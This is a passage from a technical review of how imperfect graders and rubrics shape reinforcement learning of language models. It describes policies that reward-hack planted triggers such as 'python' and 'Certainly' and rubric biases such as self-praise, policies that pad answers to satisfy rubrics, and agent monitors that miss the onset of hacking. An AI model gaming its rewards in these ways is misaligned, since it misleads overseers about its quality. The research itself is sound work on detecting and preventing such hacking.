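All five changes of model version that Sunkavalli examined shifted severity, by 19 to 133 points, but changed the correlations with human scores by no more than 0.03. If a company updated a hosted grader during training, the reward curve could jump without any change in the policy. Sunkavalli writes that "replication sharpens a biased estimate", so running the same version several times would not remove the shift.

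### What would cancel in training

These studies were designed for evaluation, where the level of a score often matters. For GRPO, a component matters only if it changes the score differences between responses to the same prompt. Kishore likewise distinguishes relative error, which reorders responses, from absolute error, which also includes shifts that affect all of them.

| Component | Effect on a GRPO update |
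|---|---|
| Judge, wording, judge × wording | Cancels if one judge and wording score the whole group |
| Difficulty of the prompt, judge × prompt | Cancels |
| Response × judge, response × wording | Remains |
| Run-to-run noise | Remains |

In the worked table, subtracting each judge's average removes the 20-point difference in severity. It leaves judge 1's scores at +14 for response A and −14 for response B, and judge 2's at −2 and +2. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which turns judge 1's scores into +1 and −1 and judge 2's into −1 and +1. Judge 2's slight preference for response B would then push the policy as hard as judge 1's strong preference for response A.

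A judge's severity no longer cancels out if different judges score different responses in the same group. Assigning judges to responses at random would therefore be a bad way to divide up grading during training, although random assignment is a good way to measure interviewers' effects in a survey. Severity also may not cancel fully when verdicts are yes-or-no, because a stricter judge rejects the borderline responses rather than lowering every score by the same amount.

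Sunkavalli's variance estimates separate essay topics from the essays written on each, so they can be used to calculate roughly what drives one judge's scores on one topic. The judge's severity and the topic's difficulty are constant there and drop out. About 72% of the remaining variance comes from stable differences between essays, 18% from the judge's own ranking of them, and 10% from run-to-run noise. Scores in training would probably be noisier, since 16 responses from one policy are likely to be more alike than essays by different students. Anand saw a similar effect when comparing only leading models: real differences between them fell to between 1.9% and 4.2% of the variance on three of four question sets.

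Messing's shares can't be converted in this way. Each item in that study combines a prompt and a response, so the 16.7% for item × judge includes some variation that would cancel and some that would not. The shares also describe an average over 141 items, where run-to-run noise almost disappears, whereas in training that noise affects every score.

Agreement pooled over many prompts can mislead for the same reason. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) found a correlation of 0.47 between a judge and the reference labels over 5,000 prompts, but only 0.27 within prompts. Using the judge to pick the best of four responses achieved 21% of the possible improvement over a random choice. Pooling can also hide a relationship. Mahmoud and colleagues found that rubric scores and false claims rose together on the same prompts during training, but the pooled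 data showed no link because hard prompts had both low scores and many errors.

Yin and colleagues carried out the analysis inside training, one criterion at a time. Let $q$ be the probability that the grader credits a given response. Across the responses to one prompt, the variance of a single verdict $v$ is

$$\text{Var}(v) = \text{Var}(q) + \mathbb{E}[q(1-q)]$$

The first term measures stable differences between responses, and the second measures noise. Suppose a grader always credits the same half of the responses on one criterion and decides every verdict on another by a coin toss. The verdicts have a variance of 0.25 on both criteria, but it is all stable difference on the first and all noise on the second. One verdict per response is not enough to distinguish the two cases, so Yin and colleagues collected five per response.

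On HealthBench, more than 40% of the learning signals came from unstable criteria. A 4-billion-parameter policy scored 46.2% when training kept every criterion and averaged the verdicts, and 49.7% when training used the same number of verdicts but dropped criteria whose differences were probably mostly noise. Instability therefore helped identify bad signals, but the filter would still keep a criterion on which the grader made the same mistake every time, and a policy can learn to exploit such a mistake.

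The most direct evidence that judges' rankings matter comes from *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), which trained the same small model on the same rubrics with five different judges. The model's HealthBench score rose from 0.257 before training to between 0.296 and 0.339 afterwards, depending on the judge. On GPQA Diamond, a science test, scores averaged over five training runs per judge ranged from 0.345 to 0.406. Severity alone is unlikely to explain these differences, because one judge scored every response in a group.

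Training on the average of two judges' scores gave a HealthBench score of 0.307, between the 0.296 and 0.338 from training with each judge alone. The HealthBench score rose to 0.347 when training also ignored the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most.

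## Finding which errors training exploits

Re-grading measures the size of a grader's errors, and a crossed design shows whether they come from the judge, the wording or chance. Neither predicts how those errors will affect a model trained on the grader's scores. In one study, a checker that at first rejected almost every correct answer did little lasting damage to a model. Another checker in the study had only one fault, accepting any answer that contained the word "python", but training with it cut the model's accuracy from 21% to below 1%.

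A developer therefore cannot tell which error caused the reward hacking from the errors' size alone. A more direct method is to add a known error to an otherwise accurate reward, train a policy on it, and compare that policy with one trained on the accurate reward.

### Random errors

Random errors are the easiest to analyse. In the earlier formula for yes-or-no rewards, a false-positive rate $\rho^+$ and a false-negative rate $\rho^-$ multiply the true difference between right and wrong answers by

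$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

Statisticians call $J$ Youden's index. It is 1 for a perfect grader, 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness, and negative for one that credits wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

If the policy gets a share $p$ of its attempts at a prompt right, subtracting the group's average from the expected reward of a response with true reward $r^*$ gives

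$$(\rho^+ + J r^*) - (\rho^+ + J p) = J\,(r^* - p)$$

This is $J$ times the value that a perfect grader would produce. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati et al., 2025) proves that the expected update is multiplied by exactly $J$ if the algorithm only subtracts the mean. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation, which the grader's errors change from $\sigma$ to $\tilde\sigma$, so its factor is $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$.

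The grader in the earlier example, with 10% false positives and 15% false negatives, has a $J$ of 0.75. With large groups, the formula gives these updates:

| Share of attempts that are right | $\sigma$ | $\tilde\sigma$ | Size of update, compared with a perfect grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.22 | 0.34 | 47% |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 75% |
| 95% | 0.22 | 0.39 | 42% |

GRPO thus loses most on prompts that the policy nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

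Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out in *Rate or Fate?* what this implies for a whole training run. If $J$ is positive, the policy still learns to give right answers, but more slowly. A $J$ of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. If $J$ is zero, the policy's accuracy merely drifts, and if $J$ is negative, training teaches it wrong answers. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 programming problems while flipping verdicts at random, with five runs per setting. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on its first attempt.

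| $J$ | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction of learning follows the sign of $J$, as predicted. The experiment doesn't show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up, because training stopped after 1,410 steps.

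At the same $J$ of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to their theory of late training, but in that theory wrong answers die out faster when there are no false negatives, which is the opposite of what happened. The factor $J\sigma/\tilde\sigma$ explains the result better. When a policy gets 13% of its attempts right, crediting 70% of the wrong ones makes rewards vary widely, while rejecting 70% of the right ones leaves nearly all rewards at zero. By this formula, the update is about 23% of its proper size with false positives and 52% with false negatives, although groups of eight responses would narrow the difference.

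Random errors can also lower the final accuracy. They weaken the effect of the reward but not of any penalty for drifting from the starting policy. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that, with such a penalty, the policy settles at a lower accuracy however long it trains. The drop varies widely between models. With 30% false positives and 40% false negatives, Qwen3-4B's accuracy on a set of competition mathematics problems was 24.9% instead of 52.2%, while Llama-3.2-3B's was 52.6% instead of 52.8%. Gupta and Joshi suspect that the training set-up caused part of the drop in these experiments because it did not limit the size of each step in the usual way.

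Two graders with the same $J$ can also have different effects on the same model. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three tests each, and flipped 10% of the test results in several ways. Flipping every result in one out of every ten groups of responses lowered the best validation score only slightly, from 0.900 without errors to 0.891. Flipping individual results independently lowered it to 0.854, though in only two runs. Whole-group flips reverse one update in ten and leave the others unchanged. Independent flips can change how the responses in a group rank, and 92% of groups with eight responses and three tests would contain at least one such flip.

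### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, distinguish random from systematic errors. An error is random if the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the answer is right. It is systematic if that chance also depends on some other property of the question or response, such as a keyword. A policy can learn to provoke or avoid systematic errors, but it can't learn to exploit random ones because no way of writing makes them more likely.

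Egashira and colleagues planted both kinds of error in an exact checker for sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained two models for 500 steps, starting from an accuracy of about 20%. The table shows accuracy on new sums after training.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Credits a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
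| Rejects right answers that use a common formula mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Credits answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Credits anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Credits anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Depending on the error, learning was delayed, reached a plateau or collapsed. Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed it, although OLMo was still well behind when the checker had rejected half of its right answers. Giving credit for near misses or for "Certainly" led to a plateau, and giving credit for "python" led to a collapse. The pattern held over three repeated runs and in a shorter run of a 32-billion-parameter model.

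The theory of random errors cannot explain the collapse, because here $\rho^+$ depends on what the policy writes. In the last three rows the checker accepts every right answer, so $\rho^-$ is zero and $J$ equals $1-\rho^+$, which is never negative. The theory therefore predicts that accuracy will rise or, at worst, drift. But an answer containing "python" earns full reward every time, whereas an honest attempt earned it about one time in five at the start of training, so training favours the word. Once every answer contains it, all rewards are equal, all advantages are zero, and nothing pushes the policy back towards correct sums. With credit for near misses, the false-positive rate reached nearly 1 by about step 50, and learning stalled there.

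A policy trained with false negatives still has an incentive to improve. In the most extreme test, the checker rejected every answer in English, which at first included nearly all the correct ones. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that caused errors in the language detector. Both then learned arithmetic, though later than they otherwise would have.

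A high false-positive rate doesn't prove harm either. When Egashira and colleagues used the exact checker at every tenth step, training was mostly delayed instead of reaching a plateau. The flawed checker's false-positive rate still usually rose to 1, because the policy had learned to write the trigger and the right answer together. They had to use the exact checker at every second step to prevent the "python" collapse.

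### Why one word stalls training and another ruins it

Policies rewarded for the trigger word "Certainly" put it in front of ordinary working, most of it correct. Policies rewarded for the other trigger word, "python", wrote what looked like Python code, followed by an arbitrary number as its output. For the sum above, whose answer is 79.637, one such response gave about −33.05.

Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. They compute each response's advantage from the exact checker and average it over the set $S_t$ of responses that contain the trigger $t$:

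$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{i \in S_t} A^*_i$$

Suppose two of four responses to an arithmetic problem are right. Each right response has a true advantage of +1, and each wrong one has −1. $C$ is +1 if the trigger appears only in the two right responses, and 0 if it appears in one right and one wrong response.

To see how well this predicts the outcome, they picked 51 phrases of three tokens that the untrained model used in 5% to 15% of its responses, and trained one policy with each phrase as the trigger. These four runs illustrate the pattern:

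| Trigger | Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases that appeared with right answers spread along with them, and accuracy reached a plateau. Among phrases that appeared with wrong answers, the common ones tended to cause a collapse, while the rarer ones died out before the policy could exploit them. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the policy learned to repeat the prompt instead of answering. The last two triggers have almost the same conditional advantage, so their difference in frequency (6% versus 13%) seems to have determined whether the model collapsed.

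Removing some of a checker's errors can make the trained policy worse. When Egashira and colleagues credited near misses on only one side of the right answer, the checker made fewer false positives at the start of training than when it credited both sides, but the trained policies were less accurate. This is probably because one-sided credit teaches a policy to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

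An error that ruins one policy can also be harmless to another. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct never wrote "python" during training, so it learned as if the checker had been exact. Policies also did not exploit the error when the checker credited "python" only half the time. A policy that can learn to get most sums right receives more reward for solving them than for using a trigger that works half the time.

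A developer who suspects a particular trigger can use the untrained policy's responses and a trusted reference to estimate the trigger's frequency and conditional advantage before training. This method doesn't help with triggers that nobody has thought of.

### A planted bias in a rubric judge

Sums have exact answers, and rubric judges give partial credit. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built a training environment called CHERRL to plant errors in a rubric-based reward. One judge scores the response against its rubric, which gives the clean score. A second judge looks for one chosen feature, and the reward is

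$$R = \text{clean score} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the response has the feature and 0 if not. The four features were specific words, phrases of blessing, praise for the response itself, and a particular layout. Wang and colleagues planted each one in two tasks, HealthBench and an instruction-following set called VerInstruct, and trained Qwen3-4B in all eight settings. The policy exploited the bonus in six of them.

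They date the onset of hacking from two smoothed curves: the average gap between the reward and the clean score, and the share of high-scoring responses that show the feature. The onset is the first step at which both curves reach set thresholds. Since any thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, they try 12 pairs and take the most frequent result. Both curves can reach their thresholds without the clean score falling. The gap is half the share of responses that receive the bonus, so the onset marks when the policy adopts the feature, which may not be when quality begins to fall.

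Wang and colleagues expected policies to find a feature sooner if it already accompanied good responses. They measured this association over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, which compares the odds that a good response has the feature with the odds that a poor one does. If 20% of good responses and a third of poor ones have it, the odds are 1 to 4 and 1 to 2, so the ratio is 0.5.

| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Onset (step) | Benchmark score after training |
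|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Blessing | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Specific words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct | Specific words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Layout | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |

Without any bonus, training gave a score of 47.4 on HealthBench and 33.3 on IFBench, the instruction-following test used for the VerInstruct policies.

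Within each task, exploitation began earlier when the odds ratio was higher. This agrees with the findings on conditional advantage, but it is based on six runs. Both of the lowest ratios were for self-praise, so some other property of self-praise could have caused the delay. Wang and colleagues suggest that the policy never exploited blessings in VerInstruct or the layout in HealthBench because it hardly ever produced them there. If so, initial frequency also matters.

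Self-praise took longest to appear in both tasks but led to the lowest scores, below those of the untrained model (42.8 and 31.7). Once a policy had found a feature, the feature's spread depended on how easily the model could produce it. When asked directly for the special layout, Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features, and the layout also spread most slowly in training.

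Wang and colleagues also used the known onsets to test whether the hacking could be detected without the clean scores. They gave a language-model agent the prompts, rubrics, responses and total scores, and had it compare early checkpoints with late ones. The best version's estimate of the onset was off by 20 steps on average, mostly because of the layout run. Monitors that examined each step separately raised no alarm in three of the six runs. All six runs contained hacking, so the test does not measure how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

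### Errors that nobody planted

Planting an error shows what it causes, because if two sets of runs differ only in that error, it explains any difference between the policies beyond the usual variation from run to run. But planting cannot show how common such errors are in real graders, because researchers choose the errors. Egashira and colleagues wrote their checker's faults by hand, and Wang and colleagues chose both the features and the size of the bonus.

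Real judges have some errors of this kind. Gupta and Joshi describe a judge that tended to accept generic opening phrases, and a policy trained on it eventually gave "Thought Process:" as 94% of its outputs. With another judge, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics problems collapsed, mostly into empty responses. These cases show that policies can find exploitable errors unaided, but they are a poor guide to how often this happens, because researchers are more likely to report a spectacular failure than an uneventful run.

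Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied a naturally occurring error with paired training runs. MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, accept some wrong programs. An extended version of MBPP adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on 250 problems, once with the original tests as the reward and once with the extra tests. The problems, random seeds and number of steps were the same, and Zhang chose the main comparison in advance. Because the original tests are incomplete, their false positives count as specification error under the definitions used here.

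These runs produced the 8.37 points of extra training reward mentioned earlier. After 400 steps, policies trained on the original tests were only 0.20 points behind on 292 held-out problems, all scored with the extra tests. The 90% interval ran from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind, well within the 1.5-point limit that Zhang had set beforehand. A loss of 0.74 points could still matter, because it would be at least a quarter of the improvement from training, which was less than 3 points.

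Some of the 8.37 points were deserved. Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, and confirmed that about 48% were wrong. Most of the others failed for different reasons, including mistakes in the extra tests. Treating the extra tests as a perfect reference would therefore have roughly doubled the count of wrong programs.

### Why the false credit did not grow

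False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Zhang then ran two other small models for 800 steps and again found no growth. This is fairly strong evidence of no growth for one of them, but the test on the other would probably have missed a rise of four percentage points.

The errors seem to have come from the untrained model. Zhang drew 16 solutions per problem before training and measured what share of the programs that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This share predicted where false positives would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80. In 9 of 11 recurring cases, untrained models already produced the same wrong output.

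The rewards gave little incentive to make more of these errors. A right program and a wrong one earn the same reward if both pass, so the update does not favour the wrong one. The update favours wrong programs only when every passing program in a group is wrong, which happened in 12% to 14% of groups with at least one pass. Even then, a wrong program for one problem rarely helps with another, whereas "Certainly" worked on every sum.

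Under weak rubric graders, by contrast, false credit grew during training. Both the total and the exploitation rate rose, so differences in how the studies counted do not fully explain the different results.

The difference in task most likely explains why Mahmoud and colleagues saw exploitation grow and Zhang did not. A rubric grader reads text, so a habit such as touching on a topic vaguely can earn credit on thousands of prompts. A test runs the program, so vague wording doesn't affect the result. Training length probably matters less, because Mahmoud and colleagues saw growth within 450 steps and Zhang saw none in 800. Model size is harder to rule out, since Zhang's largest policy had about 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest in the rubric runs had 7 billion.

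## Testing the rubric

The tests described so far mostly take the rubric as given. But a grader could apply a rubric correctly and still reward the wrong thing, and re-grading under the same rubric would find no error. To detect specification error, a developer has to compare the rubric's scores with a judgement of quality that doesn't use the rubric, or change the rubric and train again.

### The same judges with and without the rubric

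Mahmoud and colleagues ran this test on the medical policy trained with their stronger grader, GPT-OSS-120B, comparing its final responses to 500 prompts with the untrained model's. Their panel of three frontier models preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when given the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it. Of the 432 prompts on which the panel picked a winner both times, the trained policy won with the rubric and lost without it on 304 (70%).

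The judges without the rubric rated each response from 1 to 7:

| Dimension | Untrained model | Change after training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | −1.02 |

Mahmoud and colleagues conclude that this policy hacked the rubric rather than the grader, but the grader also mattered. The overall rating fell in all four of their main runs. In medicine it fell by 0.95 with the stronger grader and 2.26 with the weaker one, and in science by 0.31 and 1.65. The rubrics and prompts were the same within each domain, so more than half of the decline in the weak-grader runs probably came from the grader. The decline with the stronger grader is better evidence of a problem with the rubrics, and in science it was small.

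### What else changes when the rubric goes

Taking away the rubric changed three things at once, so the reversal can't be put down to the rubric's content alone.

The "rubric-free" judges had a short rubric of their own, so the criteria changed. Their instructions listed the five dimensions in the table, two of which penalise padding and digression. The judges also had to count false claims and mark a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, accurate answer. These instructions come close to describing in advance the faults of the trained policy, whose responses had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Doctors may well want short, accurate answers too, but the comparison is between two specifications, one of which the researchers wrote.

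How the judgements were combined also changed. With the rubric, a formula adds up the verdicts, whereas without it each judge weights the dimensions itself. Changing only the aggregation can move the same kind of reversal, as the next section describes.

Finally, the judges compared two responses side by side, which is a different task from deciding whether a response meets a criterion. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, describes attorneys whose side-by-side comparisons recovered the known order of quality almost perfectly, while their rubric scores barely did. In another study in the review, on US exams, a judge that compared answers using the rubric did about as well as ordinary rubric grading. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test side-by-side comparison with the rubric. If the panel still preferred the trained policy under that condition, the change of task could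 not explain the reversal.

It is also unclear which version of the panel was right. *Rubrics as Rewards* reports a cleaner contrast, in which judges always gave a score from 1 to 10 and only the presence of the rubric varied. For roughly 3,000 HealthBench prompts, the researchers paired an answer that practitioners had approved with a deliberately altered version. Judges of every size picked the approved answer more often with the rubric, and small judges improved most. But the altered answers did not come from a model trained to satisfy the rubric. A rubric that helps judges assess ordinary answers can still be a poor guide to answers from a policy that has trained on it for hundreds of steps. Doctors' ratings of the pairs in Mahmoud and colleagues' study would help settle which version of the panel was right, but that study has none.

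The result was milder when the comparison was repeated on HealthBench prompts. The reversal occurred on 33% of the prompts that had a winner under both methods, and the overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues say this is consistent with HealthBench's better-balanced rubrics. But those rubrics cannot explain the smaller fall in ratings, because the policy had trained on the original rubrics and the judges who gave the ratings never saw HealthBench's. The prompts are a more likely cause, since responses grew to only 1.7 times their original length on HealthBench prompts, compared with 2.8 times on the original prompts.

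### Criteria for what to include and what to avoid

Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics reward additions and rarely penalise faults. A presence-based criterion gives a response credit for containing something, such as a fact, a list or a disclaimer, while an absence-based criterion gives credit for being free of something, such as errors or invented details. An absence-based criterion does not need a negative weight, and every weight in these rubrics is positive.

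They had a language model sort the criteria for the 500 prompts:

| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
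| **All presence-based** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
| Nothing incorrect | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| Nothing forbidden | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| **All absence-based** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The remaining 1.1% fits neither group. With these weights, the improvement on presence-based criteria added about 13.4 points of reward (0.902 × 14.9), while the decline on absence-based criteria subtracted about 0.2 (0.086 × 2.0), so the policy had almost no incentive to avoid faults.

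That makes the explanation plausible, but Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Among different checkpoints' responses to the same prompt, those that met more presence-based criteria tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), while meeting more absence-based criteria was not linked to length. The correlation could arise because both length and the number of presence-based criteria met rose over training. Responses that met more presence-based criteria also tended to contain more false claims (0.20), but not a larger share of false claims (−0.01). The policy may therefore have made more mistakes mainly because it wrote more, in which case adding one criterion that limits length might achieve much of what rebalancing the rubric would. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest testing reweighting, targeted negative criteria and updated rubrics next.

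### Changing the rubric and training again

A cleaner test is to train two policies from the same starting model, with the same prompts, grader, formula and number of steps, changing only the rubric's criteria, and then score both policies with an evaluation that uses neither rubric.

*Rubrics as Rewards* comes close to this design. It trained Qwen2.5-7B on 3,500 HealthBench prompts with GPT-4o-mini as the grader, and tested each policy on 1,000 other HealthBench prompts. The model that wrote the rubrics was given a reference answer in some runs but not in others. In two further runs, the grader scored each response without a rubric, once with a reference answer for comparison and once without.

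| Basis for the grader's score | Without a reference answer | With a reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| No rubric | 23.9% | 31.7% |
| Rubric for each prompt | 32.0% | 35.9% |

In the bottom row, the grader, its task and the prompts stay fixed, so the difference of 3.9 points comes from the text of the rubrics. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8%. Rubrics that six different models wrote without reference answers gave between 31.1% and 34.2%, so the choice of writer also mattered. One weakness is that GPT-4o-mini also graded the evaluation, so if training on some rubrics led a policy to exploit this model's grading errors, the policy's evaluation score would rise too.

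The same study tested negative criteria by removing them. Policies scored 37.2% with or without the "pitfall" criteria, which describe mistakes to avoid, but 34.9% when the rubrics kept only essential criteria. This result counts slightly against the presence-and-absence explanation. However, a model wrote the pitfalls before training, so it had to guess which mistakes the policy would make. HealthBench's own rubrics also give 76% of their weight to presence-based criteria, so scores on it might hardly reflect padding. Small differences mean little here anyway, because what appears to be the same set-up scored 35.9% in one comparison and 37.2% in the other.

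More drastic changes to the rubric have a clearer effect. Gupta and Joshi report that training on negated rubrics lowered a policy's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while incomplete rubrics did gradual damage. The result comes from *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025). The reward in that paper is the usual weighted sum, but the method also shows part of the rubric to the policy while it writes, so altering a rubric may change the policy's instructions as well as its reward.

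The arithmetic of a weighted sum explains the collapse. If every criterion in a rubric with positive weights becomes its opposite, a correct grader gives $1-R$ instead of $R$. For two responses,

$$(1-R_i) - (1-R_j) = -(R_i - R_j)$$

so every advantage changes sign and training reinforces the worst responses. An incomplete rubric still pushes in the right direction on the criteria it keeps. Gupta and Joshi compare the two cases to a negative and a small positive value of $J$, the index that determines the direction of learning under random errors.

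*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* derives a limit on the damage from missing criteria. Let $g_U$ be the average update under a complete list of criteria, $g_R$ the update under the actual rubric, and $w_I$ the weights of the missing criteria. Then

$$\lVert g_U - g_R \rVert \;\le\; \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta \rVert^2}\;\cdot\;\sum |w_I|$$

The square root measures how sensitive the policy's probabilities are to its parameters. The error in one update is therefore at most proportional to the total weight of the missing criteria. This result assumes that the grader is correct and that true quality is a weighted sum. It also doesn't give the direction of the error, which is probably why incomplete rubrics can look fairly harmless in one study and damaging in another. If someone deletes half of a list of medical facts, a policy that learns to include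 the other half will probably pick up some of the deleted ones too. Omitting brevity and accuracy is more harmful, because adding text helps to meet the listed criteria but worsens both.

A developer can revise rubrics during training instead of trying to foresee every omission. *Online Rubrics Elicitation* pairs the policy's current responses to a prompt with responses from an earlier copy of the model, eight pairs at a time. A language model, o3-mini, lists differences that the rubric does not cover and turns them into new weighted criteria. The method then merges duplicates and adds about eight new criteria to the original rubric for that update.

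The researchers kept the starting model, prompts and grader fixed, and evaluated all policies on the same set of prompts, whose rubrics contained none of the new criteria. The method therefore couldn't score higher just by meeting criteria it had added. It improved results by up to 8% over training with unchanged rubrics. But the revised rubrics are also longer, and they bring o3-mini's judgement into the reward. A comparison run with the same number of extra criteria, written by o3-mini before training, would show whether writing them during training makes a difference.

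### Rubric Dropout

Yang and colleagues vary which of the rubric's criteria count, without changing the wording. At each training step, Rubric Dropout leaves out a new random share of each prompt's criteria, always keeping at least three. All 16 responses to a prompt are scored on the same reduced rubric so that their scores are comparable. Evaluation always uses the full rubric. The grader, training prompts and algorithm do not change.

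The idea is to make shortcuts less reliable. A tidy bulleted summary may satisfy "well organised" on every prompt, but under dropout it earns nothing on the steps that ignore this criterion. Let $\delta_{k,i}$ be response $i$'s verdict on criterion $k$ minus the group's average verdict, and let $u_i$ be the response's weighted lead over the group, $\sum_k w_k\delta_{k,i}$. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, the lead under dropout, $\tilde u_i$, has

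$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde u_i] = (1-f)\,u_i, \qquad \text{Var}[\tilde u_i] = f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_{k,i}^2$$

Suppose two responses each have a lead of 3, one from a single criterion and the other from three criteria worth 1 each. At $f = 0.5$ both have an average lead of 1.5, but the variance is 2.25 for the first and 0.75 for the second. A response whose lead depends on one criterion therefore gets a noisier signal. Yang and colleagues treat this as motivation rather than an established mechanism.

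They trained policies of three sizes on medical and science rubrics, and a stronger judge scored them on other prompts with different rubrics. These are its average scores between steps 400 and 600:

| Policy size (parameters) | Test set | No dropout | 30% dropout | 50% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | HealthBench-Hard | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| 4 billion | HealthBench-Hard | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
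| 1.7 billion | HealthBench-Hard | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 |
| 8 billion | ResearchQA | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4 billion | ResearchQA | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | ResearchQA | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropout raised the score in 11 of the 12 comparisons and left it unchanged in the other. Peak scores were mostly similar, so dropout helped mainly by reducing the decline afterwards. Dropping 60% of criteria lowered the 8-billion-parameter policy's medical score to 27.7, perhaps because too few criteria remained to cover what matters. A method that instead gave more weight to the criteria on which responses differed most scored even lower, at 27.0.

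Nearly all of these results come from single runs. In the one repeated experiment, the 4-billion-parameter medical policy with 50% dropout scored 26.2 the first time and 23.1 the second, which is no better than without dropout. The medical gains could therefore be due to chance. The largest policy's gains of six to seven points on ResearchQA are more convincing, but those runs also need repeating.

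Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout because a shortcut still earns reward if one copy remains. With three copies and a 50% dropout rate, all three disappear only 12.5% of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops each group as a unit, so the whole requirement disappears half the time. It beat ordinary dropout by 0.8 to 2.8 points in the reported comparisons. The 2.8-point gain comes from the later of two pairs of medical runs. In the earlier pair, ordinary dropout scored higher, 26.2 to 25.1.

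A benefit from dropout suggests that the policy was relying on shortcuts to particular criteria. It doesn't show that the rubric measures the wrong thing, because dropout rewards the same qualities as the full rubric when averaged over many steps, and it can't add criteria that the rubric lacks. At the largest policy size, dropout also reduced the overclaim fraction, which measures total false credit, from 37% to 30% on ResearchQA. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from the policy exploiting the grader's mistakes less.

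### Auditing a rubric with tied pairs

Finding a rubric's omissions through training runs is expensive, but experts can look for them beforehand by ranking pairs of responses that the rubric scores alike.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation* gives an example in which a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the only criterion is that the response mentions limewater turning milky. Two responses mention this, so both get full marks. One also claims that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds an accurate but unnecessary remark about solubility. The paper treats the first addition as a merit that the rubric doesn't reward, but sulphur dioxide also turns limewater milky, so a chemist might prefer the second response. The tie shows that the rubric is missing something, but an expert is needed to decide what to add.

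To run such an audit, a developer collects several responses to each prompt and has the best available grader, or the experts themselves, score them with the rubric. With the cheap training grader, some ties would come from the grader's mistakes rather than from the rubric. Two responses count as tied if their scores differ by less than a set threshold, as *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) defines ties when it compares scores with experts' preferences. Experts then see each pair without the rubric, choose the better response and give a reason.

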